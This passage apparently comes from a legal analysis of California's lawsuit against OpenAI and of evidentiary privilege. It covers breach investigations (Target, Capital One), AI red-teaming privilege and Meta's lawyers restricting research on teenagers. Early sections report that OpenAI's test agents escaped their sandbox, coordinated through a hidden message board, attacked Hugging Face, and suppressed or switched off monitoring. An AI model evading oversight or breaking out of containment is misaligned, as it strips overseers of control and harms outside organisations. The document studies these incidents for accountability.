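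California also relies on two disclosures that OpenAI made shortly before the suit. In early October, the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Like METR's investigation, both disclosures came too late to prove that OpenAI had notice before the attack. They are relevant to the orders California wants because a court deciding whether to restrict future tests needs to know whether the danger continues.

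All of these findings would also count as notice in a later case. If OpenAI's agents broke out again in 2027 and coordinated through another hidden message board, a claimant could show that METR had described this behaviour in August 2026 and that OpenAI itself had reported that agents could disable its monitoring. OpenAI could hardly argue that it had not foreseen the problem, and other developers would also find that argument difficult because the findings are public.

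### The dispute over OpenAI's records

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. The argument over evidence began on 4 August, when attorneys general wrote to the company to demand answers and ask it to preserve its records. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states.

A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence, and a judge can punish it for failing to do so. The letter made it hard for OpenAI to say later that it had not expected a lawsuit. A demand to keep evidence is particularly useful after an incident like this, because a company's computers may routinely delete the logs from short-lived test environments unless someone intervenes. The states cited a news report that the agents had worked through many such environments, and the deleted logs could include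 the only evidence of when the agents first got out.

Bonta's office announced its own investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. An attorney general, unlike most private claimants, can demand documents before suing. California needed that power because, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports, its new frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

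According to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the state described OpenAI's answers as "just a smattering of publicly available information," along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Those communications described selected security incidents only in general terms. California says OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company."

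OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for some of the redactions. A full description of how an agent entered another organisation's network could help criminals repeat the attack, and the organisation might object to its release. The state also sued less than seven weeks after serving the September subpoena, which is not long for a large search. But a protective order could deal with the security risk, so that risk would not justify withholding the documents from the state indefinitely.

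OpenAI's external communications are poor evidence of what it knew, because they show only what it chose to tell others, usually after it had investigated. To learn what the company knew in early July, California needs its monitoring alerts, its engineers' messages about them, and any earlier reports of weaknesses in the test environment. The state should also request everything outside evaluators sent OpenAI before the attack. If an evaluator had privately warned that agents could escape, that warning could provide the evidence of notice that the state's public case lacks.

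Still, OpenAI's answers to investigators have already raised the number of known incidents from the 27 it disclosed publicly to more than 80. That difference supports the claim that OpenAI misled the public, although the company could reply that it disclosed the serious incidents and left out trivial ones. California would have to show that the omitted incidents would have changed how people understood the company's safety claims.

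The federal government is seeking similar records. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had confirmed it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency wanted testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

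The Commission is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it too can compare a company's public statements with its records. It generally keeps the documents it collects confidential, so a private claimant would normally have to demand them from the company. The claimant would still benefit if the investigation had already made the company find and preserve them.

### OpenAI's reply

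OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that since the attack the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. It had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It had also created a framework for identifying and disclosing cases in which models act against the company's intentions. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

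These measures might persuade a judge that strict court orders are unnecessary because OpenAI has already made the changes. They also count against the accusation that it hid the attack. But they all came after the attack, so they don't show that OpenAI took reasonable care in July or that its earlier statements about oversight were accurate.

The independent report could also give California more evidence. If OpenAI relies on it in court, the state can demand the records behind it, as the Raines could if the company relied on its test scores. The state could also try to have the findings admitted as OpenAI's own statements, because the company commissioned and published the report. OpenAI might have avoided this by investigating privately, but then it would have had less to show the public and the judge.

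OpenAI also complained that the suit seemed to target it alone for a problem that all the major AI labs have found. There is some evidence that its practices were common. Johnson notes that METR told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. If OpenAI monitored its agents much as its rivals did, it can better argue that it was not unusually careless. That argument would be strongest if a court followed Choi's suggestion and judged developers by the customs of their profession.

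Relying on other labs' experience to defend its precautions is risky for OpenAI under ordinary negligence law, because a court can find common industry practice negligent, as it did in the case of the tugboat without a radio. The statement may also help California prove foreseeability. If every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI should have expected its own agents to misbehave. OpenAI could rebut this by showing that the labs recognised the problem only after the attack, but their experience would then be weaker evidence that its precautions were reasonable at the time.

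The count of more than 80 incidents raises the problem Wagner described for chemical makers. A developer that searches its logs carefully will find more escapes, and may have to admit to more, than one that never looks. California's approach reduces the advantage of not looking because it also treats the failure to notice escapes as misconduct. Whether this is enough to encourage careful searches will depend partly on whether the court gives OpenAI credit for having counted the incidents.

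### Why negligence fits better than product liability

California has not brought a negligence or product-liability claim. If Hugging Face or one of its customers sued for its own losses, negligence would fit the facts better than product liability, which generally covers products that a company has sold or otherwise distributed. OpenAI was running these models for its own purposes, and Hugging Face was neither buying nor using them.

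The Pennsylvania attorney general announced that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, while California describes experimental versions that should have stayed inside the company's research environment. One of the models was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which a claimant might compare to a product on the market. But if OpenAI had removed safeguards for the test, the version that attacked Hugging Face differed from the one a customer would receive. A court would be unlikely to call it defective merely because it lacked protections that OpenAI adds before release.

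It is also unclear what the defect would be. OpenAI wanted to measure the model's hacking ability, so a model that hacked well was working as intended. The weakness was largely in the environment around the model and in the monitoring, neither of which OpenAI was selling to Hugging Face. California's test of what an ordinary consumer would expect makes little sense here because there was no consumer. A failure-to-warn claim would fit just as poorly, since Hugging Face was not using the model and had no reason to read its instructions.

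Negligence law avoids these problems because it deals with conduct. A claimant could argue that OpenAI should have isolated the test environment properly, watched the agents continuously, or stopped the test at the first signs of escape. Earlier incidents would be relevant to each argument, as would any warning from an outside evaluator found in discovery, especially one that named the weakness the agents later used.

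Hugging Face's main difficulty in a negligence claim would be the kind of loss it suffered. An intrusion can be expensive to investigate and repair without causing physical damage, and many courts refuse to compensate purely financial losses in such claims. Customers whose datasets the agents accessed might struggle to show any loss. California does not face this obstacle because it is asking the court to stop a danger to the public and penalise unlawful practices, and neither requires proof of Hugging Face's losses.

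## Data-breach reports that companies tried to keep privileged

California accuses OpenAI of withholding details of its escaped agents. Once such a dispute reaches discovery, a company can withhold even relevant documents if they are privileged. Many recent American rulings on whether privilege covers an outside expert's findings come from lawsuits over stolen customer data.

After a data breach, a company usually hires a security firm to find out how the hackers got in. Customers who sue want to read the firm's report because it may describe precautions the company neglected. In 2015, the retailer Target mostly succeeded in keeping documents from such an investigation privileged, but in 2020 the bank Capital One had to hand over its report.

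### Attorney-client privilege

A company that claims attorney-client privilege must justify the claim for the particular documents it wants to withhold. A judge will consider who was communicating, whether they kept the communication confidential, and whether their purpose was to get or give legal advice.

Attorney-client privilege can extend to experts. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court ruled that it could cover an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's tax affairs. Courts have since applied the same reasoning to security experts. The expert must be helping the lawyer give legal advice, not giving the company technical advice it would want anyway.

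Most disputes over privilege are about purpose. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) explains that many courts ask whether legal advice was the predominant purpose of a communication. Some courts refuse protection if the communication had any other purpose. This standard is difficult for security work to meet, because the same investigation usually helps a company repair its systems, reassure its customers and prepare for lawsuits.

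In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, were not privileged. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI*, the defendant, Heppner, put questions to Claude while he was under investigation and later gave the answers to his lawyers, who conceded that they had not told him to use Claude. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* reports that Rakoff found no confidentiality and no legal purpose, but considered the fact that Claude is not an attorney enough to defeat the privilege claim.

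The April email in the cold-storage example would not be privileged either, because the evaluator was not working for a lawyer and its advice was about making the agent safer. If the developer forwarded the email to its lawyers and asked whether it could be liable, the question and the lawyers' reply would be privileged, but the original email still would not be.

### Work-product protection

Work-product protection covers documents that a party, its lawyers or its consultants prepare because they expect litigation. It prevents each side from taking the other's trial preparation. A claimant can sometimes overcome it by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and cannot get an equivalent without undue hardship. Courts protect a lawyer's own opinions and strategy more strongly.

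The protection applies only if the company had a real reason to expect a lawsuit. The possibility that a product might someday hurt somebody is not enough, so Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that the protection will almost never cover security work done before a breach. The evaluator's tests in March would have the same problem. After the vaccines spoiled in July, the developer could reasonably expect a lawsuit, so a new investigation might qualify.

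A company may want a breach investigation for business reasons as well as for litigation. Federal courts often ask whether the company would have produced a substantially similar document without the prospect of litigation. If so, the document is not protected.

### Target and Capital One

Hackers stole customers' card data from Target in 2013, and a hacker took the personal data of about 100 million Capital One customers in 2019. Both companies quickly brought in law firms and outside experts, but they organised the work differently. Two rulings describe the arrangements: *In re Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2015) and *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2020).

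| | Target's legal investigation | Capital One's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who hired the expert | Outside lawyers engaged a team from Verizon | Capital One and the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton engaged Mandiant |
| Contract | An engagement letter for work on behalf of the lawyers | A new agreement for services Mandiant had already promised before the breach |
| Purpose | To help lawyers advise Target and defend it in court | To investigate the breach and help repair the damage, under the lawyers' direction |
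| Who received the findings | Target's in-house and outside lawyers | Debevoise first, then Capital One's legal department, its board, about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant |
| Other investigations | Target's own, and one by a separate Verizon team for the card companies | A short internal report |

Banks and other financial institutions suing Target challenged 370 entries on its list of withheld material. They argued that Target would have had to investigate the breach anyway, to keep its customers and prevent another attack. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Keyes privately read a selection of the documents and upheld most of Target's claims. He relied partly on a sworn statement from Target's chief legal officer that the company had set up an internal task force to inform its lawyers. Consumers had already begun suing when Target set up the task force.

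The other investigation also helped Target. When the banks said they needed some of the protected emails, Keyes replied that they could learn how the breach had happened from the copies of computer data and the report by the card companies' Verizon team, which Target had already given them. But Target had to hand over its chief executive's updates to the board, because these discussed business concerns and neither sought nor contained legal advice. Keyes ruled only on the documents he had read. Less than two months later, Target settled with the banks for about $39 million.

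Capital One had a weaker case because it had arranged for Mandiant's help long before the breach. It signed a general contract with Mandiant in 2015, and in January 2019 the two agreed on specific services, including a final report on any incident. The agreement that Capital One and Debevoise signed after the breach covered the same services and mainly changed who directed Mandiant and who received the report first. An addendum two days later added penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system.

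Magistrate Judge John Anderson ordered Capital One to produce Mandiant's data-breach report in May 2020, and Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the order in June. Both judges accepted that lawsuits were likely when Mandiant began its investigation, but found that Capital One had not proved the report would have been substantially different if no lawsuits had been expected.

The payments also suggested a business purpose. Capital One first used a retainer that it had classed as a "business critical" expense, then paid from its cybersecurity budget, and later relabelled those payments as legal expenses. Judge Trenga treated the report's wide distribution as further evidence of a business purpose. He did not decide whether sharing the report would have ended any protection it had.

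Capital One complained that the ruling would encourage companies to stop keeping a security firm on call, or to hire an unfamiliar one after a breach. Trenga answered that companies could use different firms, contracts or teams for legal and business work. The customers' lawyers received the report under a protective order. Capital One later agreed to pay $190 million to settle the customers' claims, but it is unclear how much the report contributed to that.

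Target's use of two investigations may be difficult to copy. Card-industry rules required an outside investigation whose results Target would have to share, so it was not paying for a second one just to strengthen its claim of privilege. One interviewee told Schwarcz and colleagues that running two investigations for this purpose would be useless in any other situation. None of their interviewees recommended it, and lawyers generally thought it cost too much.

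### Applying the rules to AI red teaming

In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke nevertheless thought AI companies could learn from Target. They proposed having one team test a model's general performance and another, directed by lawyers, look for legal risks. No court had ruled on privilege for AI red teaming when they wrote, but they expected privilege to protect tests that lawyers directed in order to advise on specific laws, provided the company restricted access to the results.

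Ordinary safety testing is unlikely to qualify for privilege. Premera Blue Cross, a health insurer that suffered a breach in 2015, tried to withhold its technology audits from the previous two years. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, the court ruled that the audits were a normal part of the business and that putting lawyers in charge of them made no difference. A court would probably rule the same way on a developer's routine tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release. Making the tests compulsory probably would not change that, because technical work doesn't become legal advice just because the law requires it.

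Privilege can sometimes cover testing done before any harm occurs. In a suit against the restaurant chain Arby's, a court upheld privilege for a consultant's communications from before a data breach. Lawyers had hired the consultant only to help them judge whether Arby's complied with card-security rules. An AI developer's lawyers might similarly commission a test of whether a recruitment model discriminates by race, to help them advise on employment law.

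Some law firms now do such testing themselves. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) describes lawyers probing a shopping assistant and medical chatbots for answers that might break consumer-protection or privacy laws. This testing has a clearer legal purpose than measuring how often an agent escapes. But the firm also recommends building the tests into product design and repeating them regularly, so a claimant could argue that they are ordinary product development.

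If the developer's lawyers in the cold-storage case had hired the evaluator to help them assess liability for break-ins by the agent, the report might be privileged, which would make the case harder for the claimant. If the product team also used the report to decide whether the agent was ready for release, the claimant could argue that the developer would have needed much the same report even if no lawyers had been involved.

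An investigation after an accident has a better chance of work-product protection. OpenAI could easily have foreseen lawsuits once it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But to prevent another attack, it also needed to know how they had escaped. A report written mainly for that purpose would resemble Mandiant's, whereas a separate analysis of OpenAI's legal defences would probably be protected.

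### Sharing a report with a government institute or the public

A company can waive either protection, meaning lose it through its own conduct. It usually waives attorney-client privilege by showing the communication to an outsider, and it can also do so by circulating the communication too widely among employees. Work-product protection generally survives disclosure to an outsider unless the outsider is the company's opponent or is likely to pass the document to one.

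Attorney-client privilege does not cover a report that the UK's AI Security Institute writes after testing a model for its own purposes, because the report is not a communication between the developer and a lawyer. But a developer may waive privilege if it sends the institute a report that was previously privileged. Schwarcz and colleagues note that courts disagree about whether a company can show a document to the authorities and still withhold it from private claimants. Most US federal appeals courts that have considered the question have said it cannot. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled this way in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), even where the government had agreed to keep the documents confidential.

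The developer would have a better argument for keeping work-product protection, because an institute that only studies models is not an opponent. That argument would be weaker if the institute could pass the report to a regulator investigating the developer. Some American statutes let companies share certain cybersecurity information with the government without waiving privilege.

A developer might instead include a summary of privileged tests in the report it publishes with a model. The summary would lose its protection, and a court might order the company to produce the rest. Eichen and colleagues explain that judges consider whether the company was seeking a tactical advantage, whether it revealed only the favourable parts, and how much detail it gave.

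Publishing a short summary does not necessarily waive privilege over the full report. In *In re von Bulow* (1987), a lawyer had published a book about defending his client, and the client's opponents in a later civil suit demanded the unpublished conversations between lawyer and client. A federal appeals court held that the book had waived privilege only for the conversations it revealed, because the client had not used them in court. A developer would be at much greater risk of losing privilege over the full report if it cited the summary to a jury as proof that it had been careful.

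### Why the facts are not privileged

In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court said that attorney-client privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts. The cold-storage company could not demand a privileged memo about the agent's escapes, but it could ask the developer's head of security, under oath, whether the agent had ever escaped. Eichen and colleagues say that employees can be questioned about what a system does even if they learned it only from a privileged report.

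The claimant could also demand the developer's ordinary computer logs, because giving existing records to a lawyer does not make them privileged. If the developer had kept the version of the agent that was tested, the claimant's experts might be able to repeat the tests. Similarly, the banks suing Target could study the breach without reading the lawyers' emails.

A developer therefore cannot use privilege to deny what it knows, but privilege can still make that knowledge harder to prove. Someone who read the evaluator's report two years ago may not remember how many of the 200 runs ended in an escape, or whether the report arrived before the release.

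The claimant may not be able to question the evaluator. When a party hires an expert because it expects litigation and does not plan to call that expert at trial, federal rules generally prevent the other side from asking what the expert knows. A judge can allow those questions only in exceptional circumstances, such as when the expert examined something that no longer exists.

### A privilege for self-criticism

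Companies have also argued for a privilege for self-critical analysis, which would protect a candid review of their own failings even if no lawyer was involved. The idea is usually traced to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal judge protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings about a patient's death. The judge thought doctors would be less frank about one another's work if patients' lawyers could read their comments.

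Courts willing to consider the privilege generally expect the company to show that it reviewed itself, that the public benefits from such reviews, and that disclosure would discourage companies from doing them. The company must also have expected the review to stay confidential and have kept it confidential. An external evaluation would fit these requirements poorly because the criticism comes from outside the company.

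In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured crew member wanted the minutes of safety committee meetings held before the accident. The trial judge accepted the cruise company's claim that the minutes were privileged, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed. It held that a privilege for self-critical analysis would not cover routine safety reviews carried out before an accident, and left open whether such a privilege exists. The court reasoned that companies would rarely stop doing these reviews for fear of disclosure, since they have good reasons to prevent accidents, including avoiding lawsuits.

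The reasoning in *Dowling* conflicts with Wagner's account of the chemical industry, in which the threat of lawsuits gave manufacturers a reason not to investigate. The difference may lie in how easily victims can prove their claims. An injured sailor can usually show that an accident happened on the ship without seeing the committee's minutes, so the company gains little by not holding meetings. *Dowling* is less convincing for AI harms that nobody could trace to a model without the developer's own research.

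Most federal courts have either refused to recognise the self-critical analysis privilege or confined it to narrow areas such as reviews of medical care. California's evidence code leaves the creation of new privileges to the legislature, so a state appeals court rejected this one in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996). OpenAI therefore could not rely on it to withhold safety reviews from the families suing in San Francisco.

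### What lawyers did after the Capital One ruling

Schwarcz and colleagues studied how these rules affect the way companies investigate breaches. Between 2020 and 2022, they conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others.

None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Several lawyers blamed the Capital One ruling. One said that about 75% of their cases had included a written report before the ruling, and that at least 75% now ended without one. Another had received no reports since the ruling.

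Lawyers who did want a report often controlled its wording. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs." A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who objected to a statement that a particular server was vulnerable.

Several lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. One explained that if investigators listed nine improvements and the client made only three, a later claimant could blame the next breach on the failure to make one of the other six. Many lawyers preferred to pass on the advice orally or summarise it in their own memos. Investigators said that lawyers often garbled the advice. One investigator asked how anybody could read out a list of 7,000 internet addresses that a client needed to block or allow.

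Investigators worried that companies were losing the information they needed to prevent another breach. Staff who had heard the advice might leave, and those who stayed would find it harder to persuade managers to pay for improvements that no outside expert had recommended in writing. Some lawyers commissioned a report only when the findings were favourable, so the worst failures were the least likely to be recorded. Insurers almost never received written findings.

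The study found much less effect on security testing before a breach. Some lawyers toned down alarming assessments, and one lawyer asked investigators to leave a particularly bad assessment as a draft. But most people thought that companies would keep testing, because preventing a breach mattered more than avoiding damaging documents. This suggests that fear of lawsuits might make pre-release evaluations of AI models less candid without stopping them. That fear may affect investigations after an incident more, although OpenAI published two reports after the Hugging Face attack.

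Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews cannot establish how common these practices are or what caused them. They approached well-known firms and people whom other interviewees had recommended, so the sample was not random. They did not interview companies' own general counsel, who might have explained whether clients wanted less documentation. They also did not record the conversations, because early discussions suggested that people would be uncomfortable or withdraw. Instead, one researcher took notes, and the team later sent participants a summary to check.

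The participants also had interests of their own. Investigators earn money by writing reports and selling further services, while lawyers who specialise in breaches benefit if companies think they need a lawyer immediately. The study did not measure whether companies with written reports suffered fewer later attacks. The study is good evidence that some lawyers discourage documentation, but weaker evidence of how much this harms security.

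In *Privilege and Protection in Cybersecurity* (2019), the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, explored protecting communications about cybersecurity threats even when no lawyer was involved. Schwarcz and colleagues objected that this would cover work done before a breach, which they had found little need to protect and which claimants need as evidence of carelessness. They would protect only the response to a breach, and would require companies to disclose specific facts about what happened.

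### Insurers and the lesson for AI

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, extended the lesson to AI. They expect greater liability to lead more AI companies to buy insurance, giving insurers more influence over safety. In principle, an insurer could require better safeguards or charge careful companies less. But cyber insurers have largely failed to reduce risk this way, partly because they lack reliable information about which precautions work.

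Insurers are partly responsible for that, because they provide lawyers to manage their customers' response to a breach, and those lawyers sometimes avoid recording which safeguards were in place. This may help defeat a lawsuit, but it also deprives the insurer of information it could use to prevent the next breach. Schwarcz and Wolff think AI insurers might likewise bring in lawyers or require symbolic safeguards that reduce a company's liability without making its systems safer.

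They expect insurers to do better with risks that produce many visible accidents, such as crashes involving self-driving cars. Harm from chatbots and agents is harder to observe, and the systems change quickly. Even a victim may not know that AI was involved, for example if an attacker used it to write malicious software. They therefore favour laws that require companies to report risks and incidents, rather than relying mainly on liability.

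This prediction is based on another industry, and AI developers may behave differently. A developer that wants an independent evaluator's approval to reassure customers or governments has a reason to let the evaluator write a full report. A large developer that pays for its own losses would also have more reason than an insured company to learn from them. Neither reason would matter much if the company's lawyers expected the report to cost more in court than it was worth.

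## Whether lawyers discourage research and outside testing at Meta and AI developers

The breach lawyers described their dislike of written findings in unrecorded interviews. The evidence about Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is stronger. Judges have read messages in which its researchers repeated lawyers' advice about studies of young users, and former Meta researchers have testified to the US Senate. Most of the studies were Meta's own rather than outside tests, but the evidence shows how a company's lawyers may respond to research that could help someone sue it.

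### Four documents about research on teenagers

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023, accusing it of breaking consumer-protection law. During discovery, Meta handed over four documents and then demanded them back, claiming attorney-client privilege. Judge Yvonne Williams read them privately and, on 23 October 2025, ordered Meta to produce them.

According to the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, all four documents contain messages between Meta researchers. In two of them, the researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their work that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use that material. Another describes lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the risk from lawsuits. The last concerns legal advice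 on a presentation to executives about harmful content that teenagers saw.

Williams assumed the messages were privileged and rejected the District's argument that Meta had waived the privilege when an executive publicly denied burying research. But she applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime, a fraud or, in the District, other serious misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability, but did not decide whether it had done so. The oldest document dates from November 2022, at least five weeks after related federal litigation began.

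Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed," according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026. In July, the District's Court of Appeals denied Meta's petition for mandamus, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). Mandamus is an exceptional order, which the court would grant only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" Williams's conclusion. The appeal judges could therefore deny the petition without deciding that she was right.

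### Why California's courts disagreed

In January 2026, two California courts considered the same four documents and upheld Meta's attorney-client privilege. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains the federal ruling. The federal court accepted that a lawyer's advice to destroy or irreversibly alter evidence could lose its protection, but it found no such advice here. Researchers had discussed changing the proposal for a study called Project MYST but apparently left the wording alone. They changed the presentation slides after lawyers suggested edits, but Meta had kept the earlier versions. The court ordered Meta to produce the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice so that the claimants could compare them.

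The Los Angeles court gave lawyers' advice more protection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta, quotes the court's ruling. Under that ruling, lawyers may advise a company privately on what to research next, how to describe the findings and whether to publish them, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Claimants may criticise the company's research choices, but they cannot obtain the legal advice behind them.

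Under either California ruling, a company gains little by rewriting a finished study, because claimants can usually get the earlier version. If a lawyer persuades researchers not to study a question at all, there is no earlier version to get, and the Los Angeles ruling would also keep that conversation secret.

Another federal judge was less protective. In August 2026, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was presiding over a trial in Oakland in which four states accused Meta of misleading the public about teenagers' safety. *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that she called a lawyer's comments on ongoing research business advice and "not protected." She planned to rule on each communication separately. She said that even if a lawyer's instruction to change a report was privileged, the researcher could generally testify about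 what the report had contained before the change. That approach would make it harder for a company to hide legal vetting of routine research, including tests of an AI model.

### What former researchers told the Senate

Six current and former Meta researchers gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents in 2025. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 September, mainly about Meta's virtual-reality products.

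In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) said that lawyers reviewed sensitive research at every stage. He said they had forbidden entire studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data, demanded changes to make results less incriminating, and limited who inside the company could read the findings. After one of his studies found that virtual reality had caused emotional harm, particularly to women, a lawyer told him to remove survey questions about emotions and psychological well-being. He recalled that when he objected, the lawyer replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

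If that account is accurate, the lawyer was preventing Meta from collecting the data, which is more effective than hiding it afterwards. This would be a clear modern example of the chosen ignorance that Wagner described in the chemical industry.

In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), Savage described having led research on young people's safety in virtual reality. In written answers to senators, Savage reported never getting permission from Meta's lawyers to study children under 13. At the time, Meta was preparing to open its headsets to children aged 10 to 12.

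Sattizahn also criticised Meta's arrangements for outside researchers. In January 2024, Meta announced a pilot in which a nonprofit, the Center for Open Science, would select independent studies of Instagram and well-being. Meta kept the right to evaluate each request for data, which Sattizahn considered an effective veto. Meta would not share the posts or messages that users had seen, so researchers would struggle to link particular kinds of content to harm. Meta cited users' privacy, but Sattizahn thought it wanted to control what people learned about its products, a motive it would have even if nobody could sue.

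Meta denied the researchers' allegations, which a spokesperson called "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative" (Serino, *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee*). The company said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022, that its lawyers never edited results, and that privacy rules required it to delete data collected from young children without a parent's consent. Sattizahn replied that he and the other whistleblowers had carried out many of those studies under the restrictions they were complaining about. In the disputed case, he said, researchers had interviewed the child's mother with her consent and had collected nothing that identified the child.

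The number of studies is not evidence of what lawyers kept out of them. But Sattizahn was describing the lawyers' motives from outside the legal department, and some of the lawyers' concerns about children's data may have been genuine. The federal ruling in California is consistent with parts of both accounts, since Meta had preserved the earlier versions of the disputed documents and its staff had changed slides about harm to teenagers after lawyers suggested it.

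### How the research was used in the 2026 trials

Two juries found against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors ordered it to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). A day later, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a user named Kaley G.M. for harm from Instagram and YouTube. The Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that half was punitive damages, because jurors found that Meta and Google had acted with malice. Meta's share of that half was $2.1 million.

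Meta's internal research was part of the evidence. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive, testified at both trials. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) reports his view that the company's findings seemed to contradict how it portrayed itself in public. Even Project MYST, the study at the centre of the privilege dispute, came up in the Los Angeles testimony. According to ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* (2026), the study found that parental controls such as time limits had little effect on teenagers' compulsive use of social media.

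Outside researchers contributed too. NYU CCS's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026) credits the centre's co-director, Damon McCoy, and an affiliated research group with providing important evidence in New Mexico. The centre was describing its own work, so it may have overstated its influence on the verdict. Still, even if a company ends its own research, it cannot prevent outsiders from studying a product that anyone can use.

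In the Oakland trial, the whistleblower Arturo Béjar testified that Meta's internal studies had found far more harmful experiences among young users than the company publicly acknowledged. Meta and the states announced a proposed settlement in the trial's second week. Ruwitch (2026), in *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*, reports that Meta would pay the $17 billion over ten years if the judge approves. Meta would also have to accept an independent auditor with extensive access to its information and the right to communicate with the attorneys general.

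Meta's findings hurt it so much in New Mexico and Oakland partly because the cases were about deception, and the states could compare what Meta knew with what it told the public. A cautious company lawyer might conclude that research into harm is too dangerous, but a company could reduce that risk without doing less research, by publishing its findings or making more modest claims about safety.

Fear of lawsuits may not be the main reason a company stops a study. Meta allegedly ended Project Mercury, a 2020 study with the survey firm Nielsen, after people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), school districts suing Meta say it dismissed the results internally as tainted by media coverage of the company. Sattizahn traced much of the lawyers'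 control over research to 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies. The leak brought bad publicity and political scrutiny, so Meta had more to fear than liability.

### Lawyers' published advice on red teaming

For AI developers, the strongest evidence is lawyers' public advice. Eichen and colleagues, who proposed separate legal and business tests of AI models, say the safest course is to disclose nothing from privileged red teaming to regulators or the public. If a company does disclose something, they advise keeping it minimal and general, and leaving out specific findings, results and conclusions.

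They would also have an outside law firm hire any outside testers. The contract should say that the work is meant to help lawyers give legal advice. As few people as possible at the developer should see the results.

This arrangement would be a poor way to make an AI agent safer. If the evaluator in the cold-storage example had worked on these terms, it probably could not have published the escape route. The engineers who ran the network proxy might have received only a brief instruction to change it, without the records they needed to check for similar problems.

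Eichen and colleagues call red teaming essential to responsible AI governance and do not discourage testing itself. They advise companies that want to keep particular tests privileged. But they acknowledge that companies have a reason to avoid creating the many documents red teaming produces, since an opponent in court could use them to show that a developer knew of a flaw and did too little about it.

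Corporate lawyers give similar advice in other industries. In their brief for Meta, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice cite *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*, guidance from the Association of Corporate Counsel. They defend lawyers who review drafts so that one employee's speculation does not look like the company's conclusion. The two groups had a reason to stress how common such advice is, because they wanted the court to see Meta's lawyers as ordinary. Their defence still has some merit, since an engineer who writes "this is negligence" in an email may not know what the word means in law.

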